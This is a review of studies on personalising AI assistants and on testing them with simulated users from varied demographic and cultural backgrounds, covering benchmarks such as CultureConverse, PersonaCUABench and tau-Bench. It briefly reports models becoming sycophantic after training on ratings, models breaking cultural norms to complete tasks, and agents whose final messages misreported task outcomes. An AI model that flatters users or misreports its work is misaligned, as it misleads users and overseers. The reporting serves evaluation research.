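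The method detected a strong preference that the researchers planted in the PRISM data, so it would probably have found large, consistent differences between people. It could still have missed weaker ones. The published results for an earlier method, LoRe, were better, but its developers told Eldagla and colleagues that a bug had affected those figures.

### Demographics against a person's own history

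*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested how several kinds of personal information affect a model's accuracy on PRISM. With no personal information, the model picked the higher-rated of two answers 65.8% of the time. The table shows how accuracy changed with each addition.

| Change to the model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
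| Add how important the person said various qualities were | −0.23 |
| Add preferences learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add requests from the person's other written feedback, such as for shorter answers | +0.13 |
| Use a better general model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A person's past ratings therefore did better than demographics only in that they did almost no harm. The gain from written feedback is tiny and might not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. People did differ in stable ways, especially in how much they liked long answers, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to measure these tastes. Estimates from two separate halves of each person's conversations barely correlated (0.02 on average).

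Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, let the raters judge the results of personalisation themselves. Two years after PRISM, 530 participants from 52 countries returned to talk to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. After one answer from each, they chose their favourite:

- 31.8% of the time, it was a version trained on everybody's PRISM ratings with an extra component for each individual.
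- 28.5% of the time, it was a version trained on the same ratings without the individual component.
- 22.0% of the time, it was the original model.
- 17.7% of the time, it was a version with a description of the person in its prompt.

Most of the benefit came from training on a varied group of people. After longer conversations, the difference in how often the first two versions ranked first was small enough to be chance.

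Participants rated the prompted models 59 out of 100 on average when the description summarised their earlier conversations and preferences, and 52 when it gave only demographics. The individually trained version averaged 65. The prompted models wrote shorter answers, which explains much of why their ratings were lower, and larger models might use a description better.

*P-GenRM* (2026) also reports poor results for demographics on PRISM. Llama models given a person's demographics predicted their choices 53% to 54% of the time, compared with about 63% for a reward model fine-tuned on preference data. The models differed in training as well as in the information they received, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of demographics.

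As with survey answers, people's inconsistency limits how accurate predictions can be. Kirk and colleagues had participants rate and rank the same four conversations, and the two methods gave the same favourite only 69% of the time.

### Demographic prompts for judging texts

Demographic prompting is also unreliable when the task is to judge an ordinary text. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' predictions with Americans' ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite emails were. When the prompts contained no demographic information, the predictions were generally closer to White raters' scores than to Black or Asian raters' scores.

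The researchers then named a group in the question, for example by asking how offensive a White person would find a text. Naming a group helped GPT-3.5 predict Black participants' ratings of offensiveness but made no difference to GPT-4. It made both models less accurate at predicting Black participants' ratings of politeness. Some models also refused to answer, especially when the question mentioned Black people.

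*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) found a clearer pattern with 23 newer models. Naming a group brought base models' predictions closer to the real ratings of every group. In post-trained models, it improved predictions for White people and men but worsened them for Black and Asian people and for women. The post-trained models exaggerated how much more offensive Black raters and women found the comments. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but naming them raised the models' ratings by 0.080. For women, the real difference was only 0.003, but the models' ratings rose by 0.039.

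Occhipinti and colleagues cite earlier work, including *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which found that raters' past judgements predicted their new ones better than demographics did. Past judgements may be less useful for predicting which assistant answers people prefer, because the raters answered the same question about each text, while what a user wants from an assistant can change with the request. For example, someone who wants brief directions to a clinic may want a long explanation of the diagnosis.

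### Constraints and people that ratings miss

In all these studies, people judged an answer without having to act on it. A rater could prefer the quiet restaurant without paying its deposit. The YouGov participants also judged answers to other people's requests, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have used different criteria for their own. Community Alignment's researchers told the model writing its ready-made prompts to avoid physical and mental health, where users often face serious constraints, though annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts.

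Even with suitable data, a preference score is a poor way to represent a constraint such as the worker's budget. The expensive booking scores only 2 points below the alternative, so a friendlier or more detailed answer could make up the difference.

People can also give high ratings to answers that please them at the time but serve them badly later. In *PRISM-X*, training on ratings made the models more sycophantic, meaning they flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Participants rated sycophantic answers higher, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length.

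The raters are unusual. PRISM's are all English-speaking crowdworkers, and they are disproportionately White, Western and educated. Community Alignment is multilingual, but its annotators needed some English to read the instructions and explain their choices. In Brazil, 74% of its annotators had at least a post-secondary qualification. Many people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call.

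The researchers corrected some of these imbalances by selecting a subset of annotators balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance education. The YouGov survey matched the population on education and didn't require English outside the United States. But its participants didn't write their own requests, so the survey can't show what people with less education would ask an assistant for.

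## Testing assistants on simulated users from different backgrounds

Rating a single answer misses much of what happens when somebody uses an assistant. The warehouse worker probably wouldn't start by stating their budget, and might mention the deposit only after the assistant suggests a restaurant that takes one. Researchers test whether an assistant finds out such things in time by using a simulated user that withholds some of its information.

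The researcher first writes private facts for the simulated user, but the assistant sees only the conversation. Afterwards a judge, usually another language model, grades the transcript using the private facts and a marking scheme. For the worker's dinner, the private facts might include the budget and a colleague who doesn't eat pork, and the assistant might earn marks for suggesting a restaurant that takes no deposit.

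Hiding the private facts from the assistant tests whether it picks up hints or asks questions. If it could read the facts, it would only have to follow them. But hiding them also makes the score depend on the simulated user. If the worker never hints at the budget, the assistant fails for lack of information, and if the worker lists everything in the first message, the assistant has nothing left to infer.

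### A wedding in five stages

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CultureConverse*, built such a test for Brunei, China, Indonesia, Japan, Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. They divided the people of these ten regions into 58 identities, most of them combinations of ethnicity and religion. Three age groups and two genders for each identity made 348 personas. One is a Malaysian Chinese father, aged 35 to 54 and Taoist or Buddhist, whose child is getting married in a hotel. His conversation went through five stages:

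1. A program paired the persona with one of 420 templates for everyday problems, which mention no particular culture, to make a "seed". Half of the seeds are ordinary requests like the father's. A quarter put the user in an unfamiliar cultural setting, and a quarter contain a taboo or safety risk that a careless assistant would miss.
2. GPT-5 mini expanded the seed into a "blueprint", using passages from Wikipedia and a list of 962 taboos. The father wants space for a morning tea ceremony and needs the hotel's terms in writing. A good assistant should suggest a written clause that lists the permitted rituals. A bad one accepts verbal promises, or overlooks the conflict between the rituals and the hotel's safety rules.
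3. The same model divided the blueprint into "shards", three to five steps that each have an aim, some hints to drop and conditions for moving on. These keep the father from revealing everything at once.
4. GPT-5 mini played the father in a conversation with the assistant.
5. GPT-5 mini then judged the conversation. It scored the assistant from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and gave three more scores for how realistic the conversation was.

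The father began by asking what the hotel should put in writing, because the banquet manager kept hinting at extra fees. The assistant gave him a checklist and then a short clause to add to the contract. In his third message he wrote, "actually you missed fire safety for incense", and asked how to raise the subject. The judge gave the assistant 5 for helpfulness and 4 each for honesty and harmlessness.

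The assistant should have noticed the conflict over fire safety. The simulated father pointed it out instead, and the assistant still got full marks for helpfulness. This conversation therefore tests how well an assistant handles a constraint it has been told about, rather than whether it can infer one.

Tan and colleagues also had to stop the simulated users from all talking alike. Before each reply, a formula picks one of 40 styles, such as doubting the advice or admitting something embarrassing, and the model adapts the style to the persona. The formula ignores culture, so whether a simulated Japanese grandmother argues with the assistant is a matter of chance. The conversations therefore can't show whether real Japanese grandmothers argue with assistants more or less than other people do.

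### Eighteen assistants and one judge

Each of 18 assistants had 14,610 conversations, half in English and half in a language of the persona's region. None of the 18 is among the strongest models of late 2026. The average of the three assistance scores ranged from 3.25 for Mistral Small to 4.28 for GPT-5 mini. On average, the assistants avoided every listed taboo and safety risk in 81.2% of conversations, and GPT-5.4 did best at 91.0%.

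GPT-5 mini, which wrote the scenarios, played the users and marked the answers, also ranked first. Two other GPT models took the next two places, mainly because of their honesty scores. The three scored between 4.28 and 4.60 on honesty, and no other assistant scored above 4.01. On helpfulness, GPT-5 mini was still first, but GPT-5.4 mini was slightly below average. The GPT models may really handle uncertainty more carefully, but the judge may also give higher scores to the way its own family of models expresses doubt.

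To check the judge, Tan and colleagues recruited 42 people from the regions and collected three human ratings for each of 1,250 conversations. The judge's scores were within one point of the human average 90.1% of the time, with an average gap of 0.58 points. Two individual raters were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, with an average gap of 0.73 points.

The average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's, so this doesn't mean the judge is better than a person. If raters make independent errors of similar size, the gap between a fourth person and the average of three should be about √(2/3), or 0.82, times the gap between two people. That gives 0.73 × 0.82 = 0.60, so the judge did about as well as one more human rater would have.

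The more serious problem is that all 1,250 conversations people rated came from a special mode in which GPT-5 mini was the assistant and could see the hidden information. The judge scored these slightly lower than people did, by 0.13 points, so it didn't overrate GPT-5 mini in absolute terms. But the check can't rule out that the judge was even stricter with Mistral or Claude.

Tan and colleagues also tried ten other judges and every possible panel of three. Of the single judges, GPT-5 mini agreed best with people, and the best panel was only marginally closer to the human average. Some judges were far harsher, including Grok 4.20, whose scores averaged 1.1 points below people's, so a score of 4.28 means little unless the reader knows which judge gave it.

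### Identity, region and language

The identities that GPT-5 mini served best and worst differed by 0.165 points. Tamil Hindu and Indian Muslim personas in Southeast Asia were among the lower-scoring. The gap between men and women was 0.011 points. The identity gap is small compared with the one-point gap between the best and worst assistants, though Tan and colleagues call it wide. Some of it is probably due to chance, because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of 58 averages, each based on about 250 conversations.

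Comparisons between regions are harder to trust. The judge scored Vietnamese conversations 0.45 points lower than Vietnamese raters did, Chinese and Korean ones about 0.3 lower, and Japanese ones 0.09 higher. These figures include the scores for realism. The judge may treat the regions differently, or raters in some countries may give higher marks. Either way, an assistant that served Vietnamese and Japanese users equally well could receive scores about half a point apart.

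Some assistants' scores changed with the language used. The Gemini models scored 0.10 to 0.25 higher in the local language than in English, while DeepSeek V3.1 scored lower. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Tan and colleagues tested separately, dropped from 3.03 in English to 2.46 in the local language. SEA-LION, a model of similar size built for Southeast Asian languages, dropped only from 2.83 to 2.76.

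However, the "native" languages only roughly match the personas' identities. Uyghur personas write in Mandarin, Khmer personas in Vietnam write in Vietnamese, and Ilocano personas in the Philippines write in Filipino. A good score for local languages is therefore no evidence that an assistant can help an Ilocano speaker in Ilocano.

### What the hidden facts were worth

Showing GPT-5 mini the private facts, the taboos and the marking scheme raised its average score by only 0.13 points, but cut the share of conversations with a violation from about 12% to 7%. Knowing about the user in advance seems to have done more to prevent mistakes than to improve the advice as a whole.

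Tan and colleagues selected 27,860 conversations of this kind with perfect scores and fine-tuned Llama and SEA-LION on them. They then tested both models on new conversations without the hidden facts, and on existing tests that involve no conversation.

| | Llama before | Llama after | SEA-LION before | SEA-LION after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance score, English | 3.03 | 3.10 | 2.83 | 2.88 |
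| Assistance score, local language | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.76 | 2.79 |
| Multiple-choice questions on culture | 56.1% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| Spotting unsafe text (F1 score out of 100) | 58.9 | 61.4 | 16.1 | 16.9 |

Everything in the table improved slightly, and Tan and colleagues describe the result as proof that the approach is feasible. In English, Llama became considerably more helpful (up 0.36) but a little less honest (down 0.11). Its honesty may have fallen because the training answers relied on facts the user had never mentioned, and a model that copies such answers may learn to give confident advice based on guesses. But SEA-LION's honesty rose, so the training doesn't always make models less honest.

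### When a norm gets in the way

An assistant may know a norm and still break it to finish a task. *LiveCultureBench* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off in a simulated town of 1,000 residents, whose ages, occupations and nationalities follow the census for Melbourne. The model under test plays a resident rather than an assistant, with a goal and a list of errands to complete between 7:00 and 22:00. Each location has norms for the resident's nationality, such as not speaking loudly in a hospital waiting room, and the other residents are instructed to tempt the model into breaking them. After each action, a judge model records which errands the resident has finished and which norms they have broken.

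Pham and colleagues found that models would sacrifice culturally appropriate behaviour to complete tasks, and that performance fell considerably as scenarios became more multicultural. The models were playing people, so simulated users may have the same problems. A simulated user that puts the task before a cultural norm may accept a restaurant that a real person would refuse, and an assistant that ignored the norm would pass the test.

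The scoring could also hide serious violations. At each step the judge calculates the share of local norms that the resident has broken, and the final score is the average over the day. Suppose a resident breaks one of ten norms once in a day of 31 steps. The violation rate is 0.1/31, or about 0.3%, whether the resident talked too loudly or served pork to a Muslim guest.

Pham and colleagues deal with an unreliable judge by having it produce several judgments of the same action. They use human judgments to calibrate how many are needed for at least one to be acceptable with a chosen probability. This shows how uncertain the judge's output is, but a person may still have to decide which judgment is right.

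### The same errand for 44 people

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) varies the user's circumstances more than their culture. It tests computer-use agents, assistants that operate a web browser on the user's behalf. Its 74 tasks come from two existing benchmarks. The agent looks for information on live websites in 38 of them, and in the other 36 it completes an action on a copy of a real site, such as booking a stay or sending a job offer.

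For each task, GPT-5.6-terra received the original instruction and a profile with 37 attributes, rewrote the request as that person might phrase it, and then answered the agent's questions in character. The agent saw neither the profile nor the original instruction. Each of 11 domains, such as food or travel, had one persona from each of four groups, for a total of 44. Nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also attempted every task in its original wording. Completion in the table is the average share of a task's requirements that the agent met, and satisfaction is the simulated user's rating from 1 to 5.

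| Who asks | Age, education and household income | Completion | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | No persona | 0.689 | 4.04 |
| Experts | 25–54, master's degree, $100,000–200,000 | 0.504 | 3.59 |
| Practical users with a deadline | 25–54, bachelor's degree, $50,000–100,000 | 0.445 | 3.33 |
| Young adults | 18–34, some college, under $25,000 | 0.414 | 3.42 |
| Older adults | 65–84, secondary school, $25,000–50,000 | 0.402 | 3.10 |

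Average completion for the personas was 0.441, or 36% below the original. Every model did worse with the personas, by 28% to 45%. One of the "practical" personas resembles the warehouse worker. This user is a recent immigrant with an entry-level job, a modest income and a language barrier, and needs help with travel. On the 12 travel tasks, completion fell from 0.73 with the original instruction to 0.50 with this persona.

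The results don't show that age itself causes the trouble. The older personas also have less education and money than the experts, and no older persona was both wealthy and highly educated, so the effects of these traits can't be separated. The differences between the three lower groups are also small compared with the margin of error. The gap between all the personas and the original instruction is much better established.

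Even that gap comes partly from the scoring, because the checks compare the result with the original instruction, which the simulated user didn't send. In one health task, the original instruction named three businesses, but the older user only asked for a gym nearby. The agent found a suitable gym that wasn't one of the three, so it failed every requirement even though it satisfied the user.

### Raised, engaged and met

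To find out where the points went, Li and colleagues had a judge give each requirement three labels. A requirement is raised if the user stated it, clearly implied it or confirmed it when asked. It is engaged if the agent did anything about it, rightly or wrongly, and met if the outcome satisfies it. A constructed version of the worker's dinner shows how the labels work:

| Requirement | Raised | Engaged | Met | What went wrong |
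|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table for eight on Friday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| At most $20 each | Yes | Yes | No | The agent chose a menu at $28 |
| No deposit | Yes | No | No | The agent ignored the request |
| Near a bus stop | No | No | No | The user never mentioned it |

Completion here is 1/4. Li and colleagues then looked at the 1,230 persona runs that scored lower than the original instruction had with the same task and model, and gave each a main cause:

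- In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user had raised but still got at least one requirement wrong.
- In 17.1%, the agent lost points only on requirements that the user had never raised.
- In 2.1%, the agent ignored something the user had raised.
- In 20.9%, the agent stopped before the final step, such as pressing "send". In just over half of these, or 11.2% of the total, the user had asked it to.

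Older users left the most requirements unstated, which explained 22.9% of their lower-scoring runs, compared with 6.2% for experts. Experts more often stopped to ask for a draft or to finish the job themselves, which accounted for 20.2% of their lower-scoring runs. This may be why experts had the lowest completion on professional tasks, although they did best overall.

The requested stops affected average completion more than one would expect from the 11.2% figure. They all occurred on tasks that a program marks as passed or failed, so each one lost a full point, while many of the other runs lost only part of a point. The stops occurred in 138 of the 2,664 persona runs, and counting them as successes would raise average completion from 0.441 to 0.493 and remove about a fifth of the drop.

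The largest category's share, 59.9%, depends on how accurately the judge applied the labels. Two people checked the judge's labels on 22 of the tasks and agreed with it about 96% of the time on whether the agent had engaged with a requirement. However, agreement would have been high even by chance, because the judge marked almost 96% of requirements as engaged. Two raters who each marked 96% of requirements as engaged at random would agree 92% of the time.

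Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. On "met", it was 0.72 for one annotator and 0.75 for the other. It was lower on "engaged" (0.30 and 0.55) and "raised" (0.20 and 0.47), so the completion scores are more reliable than the breakdown of causes.

### A simulated user with two sets of wishes

The simulated user's satisfaction often differed from the task score. Among runs that met every requirement, 62.7% of those with personas got the top rating, compared with 84.1% of those with the original instruction. Simulated users also believed that the agent had done the job in 56% of the failed action runs. In some of these, the agent had stopped because the user asked it to, and in others its final message misreported the outcome. After seeing what had changed on the site, users still believed that the agent had done the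 job in 27% of the failed action runs.

A hiring task shows how unstable the ratings can be. An older simulated user with a small budget asks the agent to confirm a fixed price before it sends an offer to a freelancer. MiniMax M3 prepared the offer, stopped before sending it, and got 5 out of 5. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also prepared an offer, for $1,800, and told the user it hadn't sent anything, but the same simulated user gave it 2 out of 5.

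This is partly because the simulated user's profile leads it to ask for a draft, while its original instruction is to send the offer. In runs where the agent stopped as requested, the simulated user's average rating fell from 3.69 when the agent finished to 1.86 after the simulated user saw that nothing on the site had changed. A real person who had asked for a draft would expect the offer to be unsent.

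### Showing the profile and forcing a question

Li and colleagues tried two ways to recover the lost points, both with GPT-6 Astra. They first showed the agent the user's profile. On information tasks, completion fell slightly, by 0.027 on average and by 0.070 for older users. The agent wrote shorter answers for older users (the median fell from 2,688 characters to 2,378), and these answers met fewer requirements. Older users' ratings didn't improve. Experts received longer answers and gave ratings 0.34 points higher, but their completion didn't rise. On action tasks, the overall change was small enough to be due to chance.

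The profile unsurprisingly failed to restore completion, because it describes the person, while the marking scheme comes from the original instruction. Knowing a retired woman's budget would not reveal which three businesses the instruction had named. But the shorter answers are worrying. The agent left out things that older people had asked for, apparently because it assumed they want less information.

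Next, the researchers made the agent ask at least one question before acting. Completion for the personas hardly changed, from 0.434 to 0.421. On action tasks with the original instruction, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472 because the simulated user replied with constraints that weren't in the instruction.

The simulated users had caused similar trouble in the main experiment. On one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four personas said 2025 or 2026, but the site had data only for 2024, so all four runs failed. Of the simulated users' answers, 78% added details that weren't in the task and 9% contradicted it. The agents' questions were also poorly chosen, since only 24% concerned a requirement that the user had left out. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether questions help real people, who usually know which year they want to travel.

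### Doing the task and meeting the need

Deng and colleagues avoid most of the problems caused by changed requests. In *PersonaChatBench*, each simulated user has a private card that describes how the person seeks help: how much they know about the subject, how readily they disclose things, how much explanation they want or how quickly they decide. The facts of the task stay the same for everybody. In five of the six domains, the conversations about a task also share the opening question and the assistant's first reply, so everything up to that point is identical. A neutral user without a card provides a comparison. (In the sixth domain, mathematics tutoring, the simulated students write their own openings.)

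The benchmark has 806 tasks, and Deng and colleagues used it to test 20 models. The table gives four models' task scores out of 100. These scores don't measure whether the assistant met the person's needs.

| Model | Health | Coding | Mathematics | Finance | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.9 | 94.7 | 97.6 | 64.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 50.6 | 82.7 |
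| Gemini 3.8 | 45.7 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 45.5 | 94.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 80.7 | 43.1 | 22.7 |

MiniMax M3 ranked first of 20 models in health and last in customer service, so a model's average across domains is a poor guide for a developer whose product serves only one. Deng and colleagues also found that models' relative strength in meeting personal needs varied by domain.

Deng and colleagues left travel out of the table comparing task scores because finishing the task can conflict with meeting the traveller's needs. The original task score rewards the assistant only if the traveller records a choice, but some simulated travellers want to compare more options or put off the decision. An assistant that hurried them into booking would score well while serving them badly. A similar conflict is possible in health, where asking more of the relevant questions raises the score even if the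 patient doesn't understand many of them.

The needs score also misses users who don't speak up, who are among those a developer most needs to hear about. The judge considers a need only after the user has expressed it and the assistant has had a chance to respond, which is fair because the assistant can't read the card. But if a patient is too embarrassed to say they don't understand and ends the conversation, that doesn't count against the assistant.

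Deng and colleagues also audit whether each simulated user follows its card and sticks to the facts of the task. The audit catches a simulated patient who invents a symptom, but it doesn't show whether real patients with little medical knowledge behave as the card describes.

### When the marking scheme is a guess

In *CultureConverse*, a language model also wrote the marking scheme, which can contain stereotypes of its own. In one conversation, a Christian woman from Malaysian Borneo says that her neighbour brought *tuak*, a rice wine, to a dinner and now expects her to return the favour. She has two days and little money. The assistant suggests a small jar of *tuak* with a handwritten note. The judge gives this the lowest possible score for harmlessness, because the hidden notes list serving alcohol to Muslim guests as a taboo.

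The neighbour had brought the wine, so they were unlikely to be offended by getting some back. The woman later mentions "mixed neighbours", and a word of caution might have been sensible. But the judge applied a rule about a group to someone whose behaviour had already shown that the rule probably didn't fit. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to trust rules about groups over what the user had told it.

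In another scenario, the assistant earns credit for guessing about religion. A young woman in Singapore is cooking for a client from Kelantan, a mostly Muslim state in Malaysia, and the assistant should infer from his home town and form of address that he probably doesn't eat pork. It may suggest asking about his diet, but it loses credit if it suggests asking his religion. If the guess is wrong, avoiding pork inconveniences the host very little. Guessing from a person's origins could do more harm if it leads the assistant to withhold something from them.

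PersonaCUABench's profiles include details that would matter greatly to a real user, such as poor eyesight or a need for assistive technology, but the simulated users rarely mentioned them. According to a judge that read only their messages, they clearly expressed 15.4% of their profile's dimensions on average, and they made accessibility needs clear in 2.6% of runs. The benchmark therefore can't show how well agents serve people with disabilities.

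The human check on satisfaction has a similar weakness. The two people who checked the labels also rated the results on behalf of all 44 personas. Each matched the simulated user's score exactly about 37% of the time and came within one point almost 80% of the time. But they worked from written profiles, so when they rated a result for a retired person on a small income, they too had to imagine what that person would think.

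## Checking simulated users against real users in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared how often the same AI assistant succeeded with real people and with a simulated user making the same requests. The real people were in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

### A shop and its scripted customers

The requests came from τ-Bench, a widely used test from 2024 in which an assistant serves the customers of an airline or an online shop. The assistant can look up and change orders, but it has to follow the company's rules. A language model plays the customer and follows a written instruction. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, its prompt also tells it to reveal information gradually and not to make things up. At the end, a program checks whether the company's database is in the right state, and the assistant passes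 or fails.

Seshadri and colleagues used only the shop. In one task, the customer has a constraint like the warehouse worker's. The order costs more than $1,160, but the card has only $1,131 left. The customer asks to split the payment between two cards. If that isn't possible, they ask about cancelling the most expensive item, then switching everything to the cheapest version, and finally cancelling the whole order. Somebody who forgets a step may end up with the wrong order, and the test counts that as the assistant's failure.

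GPT-4o played the assistant throughout. The researchers ran it five times on each task with a simulated customer, then picked 18 tasks covering all six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o always managed to exchange a desk lamp for the cheapest one available but never managed to exchange a small water bottle for a larger one. The researchers also deleted names and hints about personality from the instructions, so one generic simulated customer represented everyone.

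The researchers recruited groups of about 40 people, and each person did four tasks. The participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34. The Americans came from three age ranges and reported speaking either Standard American English or African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. The researchers kept only White people who mostly used the standard variety and Black people who mostly used AAVE, so the two dialect groups also differ in race.

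### The calibration gap

To compare the simulated customer with real ones, Seshadri and colleagues used the calibration gap, the average difference between the assistant's success rates with simulated and real users on tasks of equal difficulty. If $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks are at difficulty level $b$, and $p_{\text{sim}}(b)$ and $p_{\text{real}}(b)$ are the two success rates at that level, then

$$\text{gap} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,p_{\text{sim}}(b) - p_{\text{real}}(b)\,\bigr|.$$

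Suppose there are six hard tasks and twelve easy ones. On the hard tasks, the assistant succeeds with 20% of simulated users and 40% of real ones, a difference of 20 points. On the easy tasks, it succeeds with 80% of simulated users and 70% of real ones, a difference of 10. The gap is 6/18 × 20 + 12/18 × 10 = 13.3 points. The overall success rate is 60% with both kinds of user, so a developer who compared only the totals would miss both differences.

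In the study, the assistant succeeded 50.0% of the time with the simulated customer and 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English. These averages nearly matched because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The simulation made hard tasks look harder than they were with people and easier tasks look easier, so the gap was 11.7 points when tasks were compared by difficulty.

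Some of that pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the researchers set the difficulty levels from only five simulated runs. If the assistant succeeds at a task 20% of the time, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the task will be labelled impossible. People will then seem to do better than the simulation predicted. The reverse happens with easy tasks. The small number of runs can't explain differences between groups of people, though, because the labels were the same for every group.

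### Differences by dialect, age and country

With AAVE speakers, the assistant succeeded 39.4% of the time, and the gap was 20.3 points. The lower success rate accounts for about half of that gap, because an assistant that succeeds 50.0% of the time in simulation and 39.4% of the time with real people must have a gap of at least 10.6 points. No single simulated customer could have matched both groups of Americans.

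The difference between the dialect groups grew with age. The most informative figures are for argument errors, where the assistant takes the right kind of action but gets the details wrong, such as exchanging a keyboard for the wrong model. The table shows how often these errors happened. With the simulated customer, the rate was 32.2%.

| Age | Standard American English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 27.9% | 36.8% |
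| 35–54 | 24.5% | 37.8% |
| 55 and over | 23.2% | 45.8% |

The oldest speakers of Standard American English had the fewest of these errors and the oldest AAVE speakers had the most. A single "older adults" group, like the one in PersonaCUABench, would average the two and hide this difference.

Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for both AAVE speakers and Indian participants. The larger gap for Indian participants means that the simulation predicted their results less well, which could happen even if their overall success rate were the same as everyone else's. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, so the study provides no good evidence that the assistant served Indians, Kenyans or Nigerians worse than Americans.

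Small groups also make the gap larger. Forty people doing four tasks each produce 160 conversations, or about 27 at each difficulty level. If the true success rate at a level is 50%, a sample of that size is typically off by about 10 points. The formula counts every error as positive, so these errors don't cancel out.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, give an idea of how much chance contributes. They had 451 people in the United States play the customers in 165 τ-Bench tasks, covering both the shop and the airline. Three separate batches of people did all the tasks, and the average gap between batches was 8.1 points. The gap between people and GPT-4o as the simulated customer was 9.6, hardly any larger. Measured against that, the 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English may be mostly noise, while 20.3 is hard to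 put down to chance. (The comparison is rough, because the studies used different tasks and a different assistant.)

The assistant's success rate also moved by up to 9 points when Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that simulated the customer. That is nearly as large as the 11-point difference between the two American groups.

### Polite, inquisitive and exact

In Seshadri and colleagues' study, simulated and real conversations were about equally long, but simulated customers used words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people. Simulated customers also asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people overall and 4.3% for Nigerian participants.

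Zhou and colleagues give an example of how this can make an assistant's job easier. A customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the assistant asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person needed eight.

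The two kinds of customer also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty, and decided who was responsible:

| Who caused the failure | Simulated customers | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| The user | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Something else | 8.9% | 2.2% |

The researchers suggest that simulated users follow their instructions more exactly than people, who misunderstand them or carry out only part of them. A developer who read only the simulated failures would probably try to make the assistant change orders more accurately, and might never notice that it needs to help customers who leave something out.

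However, some of the human mistakes come from the study itself. A participant can forget that the new keyboard should have clicky switches, because the keyboard isn't theirs. Someone who had paid for a keyboard would be less likely to forget, so real customers may cause fewer failures than these participants did.

Politeness is also a poor explanation for the difference between dialects. Speakers of Standard American English used polite words in 19.1% of messages and AAVE speakers in 19.7%. The two groups wrote messages of almost equal length and asked questions about equally often. The difference in success remained in a statistical model that accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. GPT-4o may have understood AAVE less well, but the error counts alone can't show whether it misread what people wrote or the two groups left out different details.

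### Changing the customer's prompt

Seshadri and colleagues tried two small changes to the simulated customer's prompt. One was an instruction to use polite words at most once or twice in a conversation. The other gave the customer a name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The table shows how each changed the calibration gap, in percentage points. A negative number means the simulation came closer to the real participants.

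| Participants | Less politeness | Local name and city |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | +2.4 | not tested |
| AAVE, all ages | −4.9 | not tested |
| India | −6.2 | −7.9 |
| Kenya | −4.2 | +8.6 |
| Nigeria | +1.0 | +0.5 |

When the simulated customers were less polite, the gaps for the two American groups were nearly equal, at about 14.1 and 15.4 points. This was partly because the simulation had become worse for speakers of the standard variety. The assistant's overall success rate with simulated customers fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, further from its rate with speakers of the standard variety and closer to its rate with AAVE speakers.

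These changes are hard to interpret because the researchers recalculated the difficulty levels after each one. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to another level when the simulated customers became less polite. With only five runs per task, several would probably have moved even if the prompt had stayed the same.

The name and city had even less consistent effects. The gap narrowed by 7.9 points for India but widened by 8.6 for Kenya, which suggests that naming a country may not be a reliable way to simulate its users. The conversations contained no obvious stereotypes or cultural references, and the assistant's success rates (55.6% for simulated Indians, 51.1% for Kenyans and 47.8% for Nigerians) differed by little more than their margins of error, so a developer without real participants from Kenya could not have known that the change had widened the gap there.

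Giving the model a longer list of human habits to imitate didn't work either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for humans, and the calibration gap grew from 18 to 29 points.

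### A newer assistant on the same test

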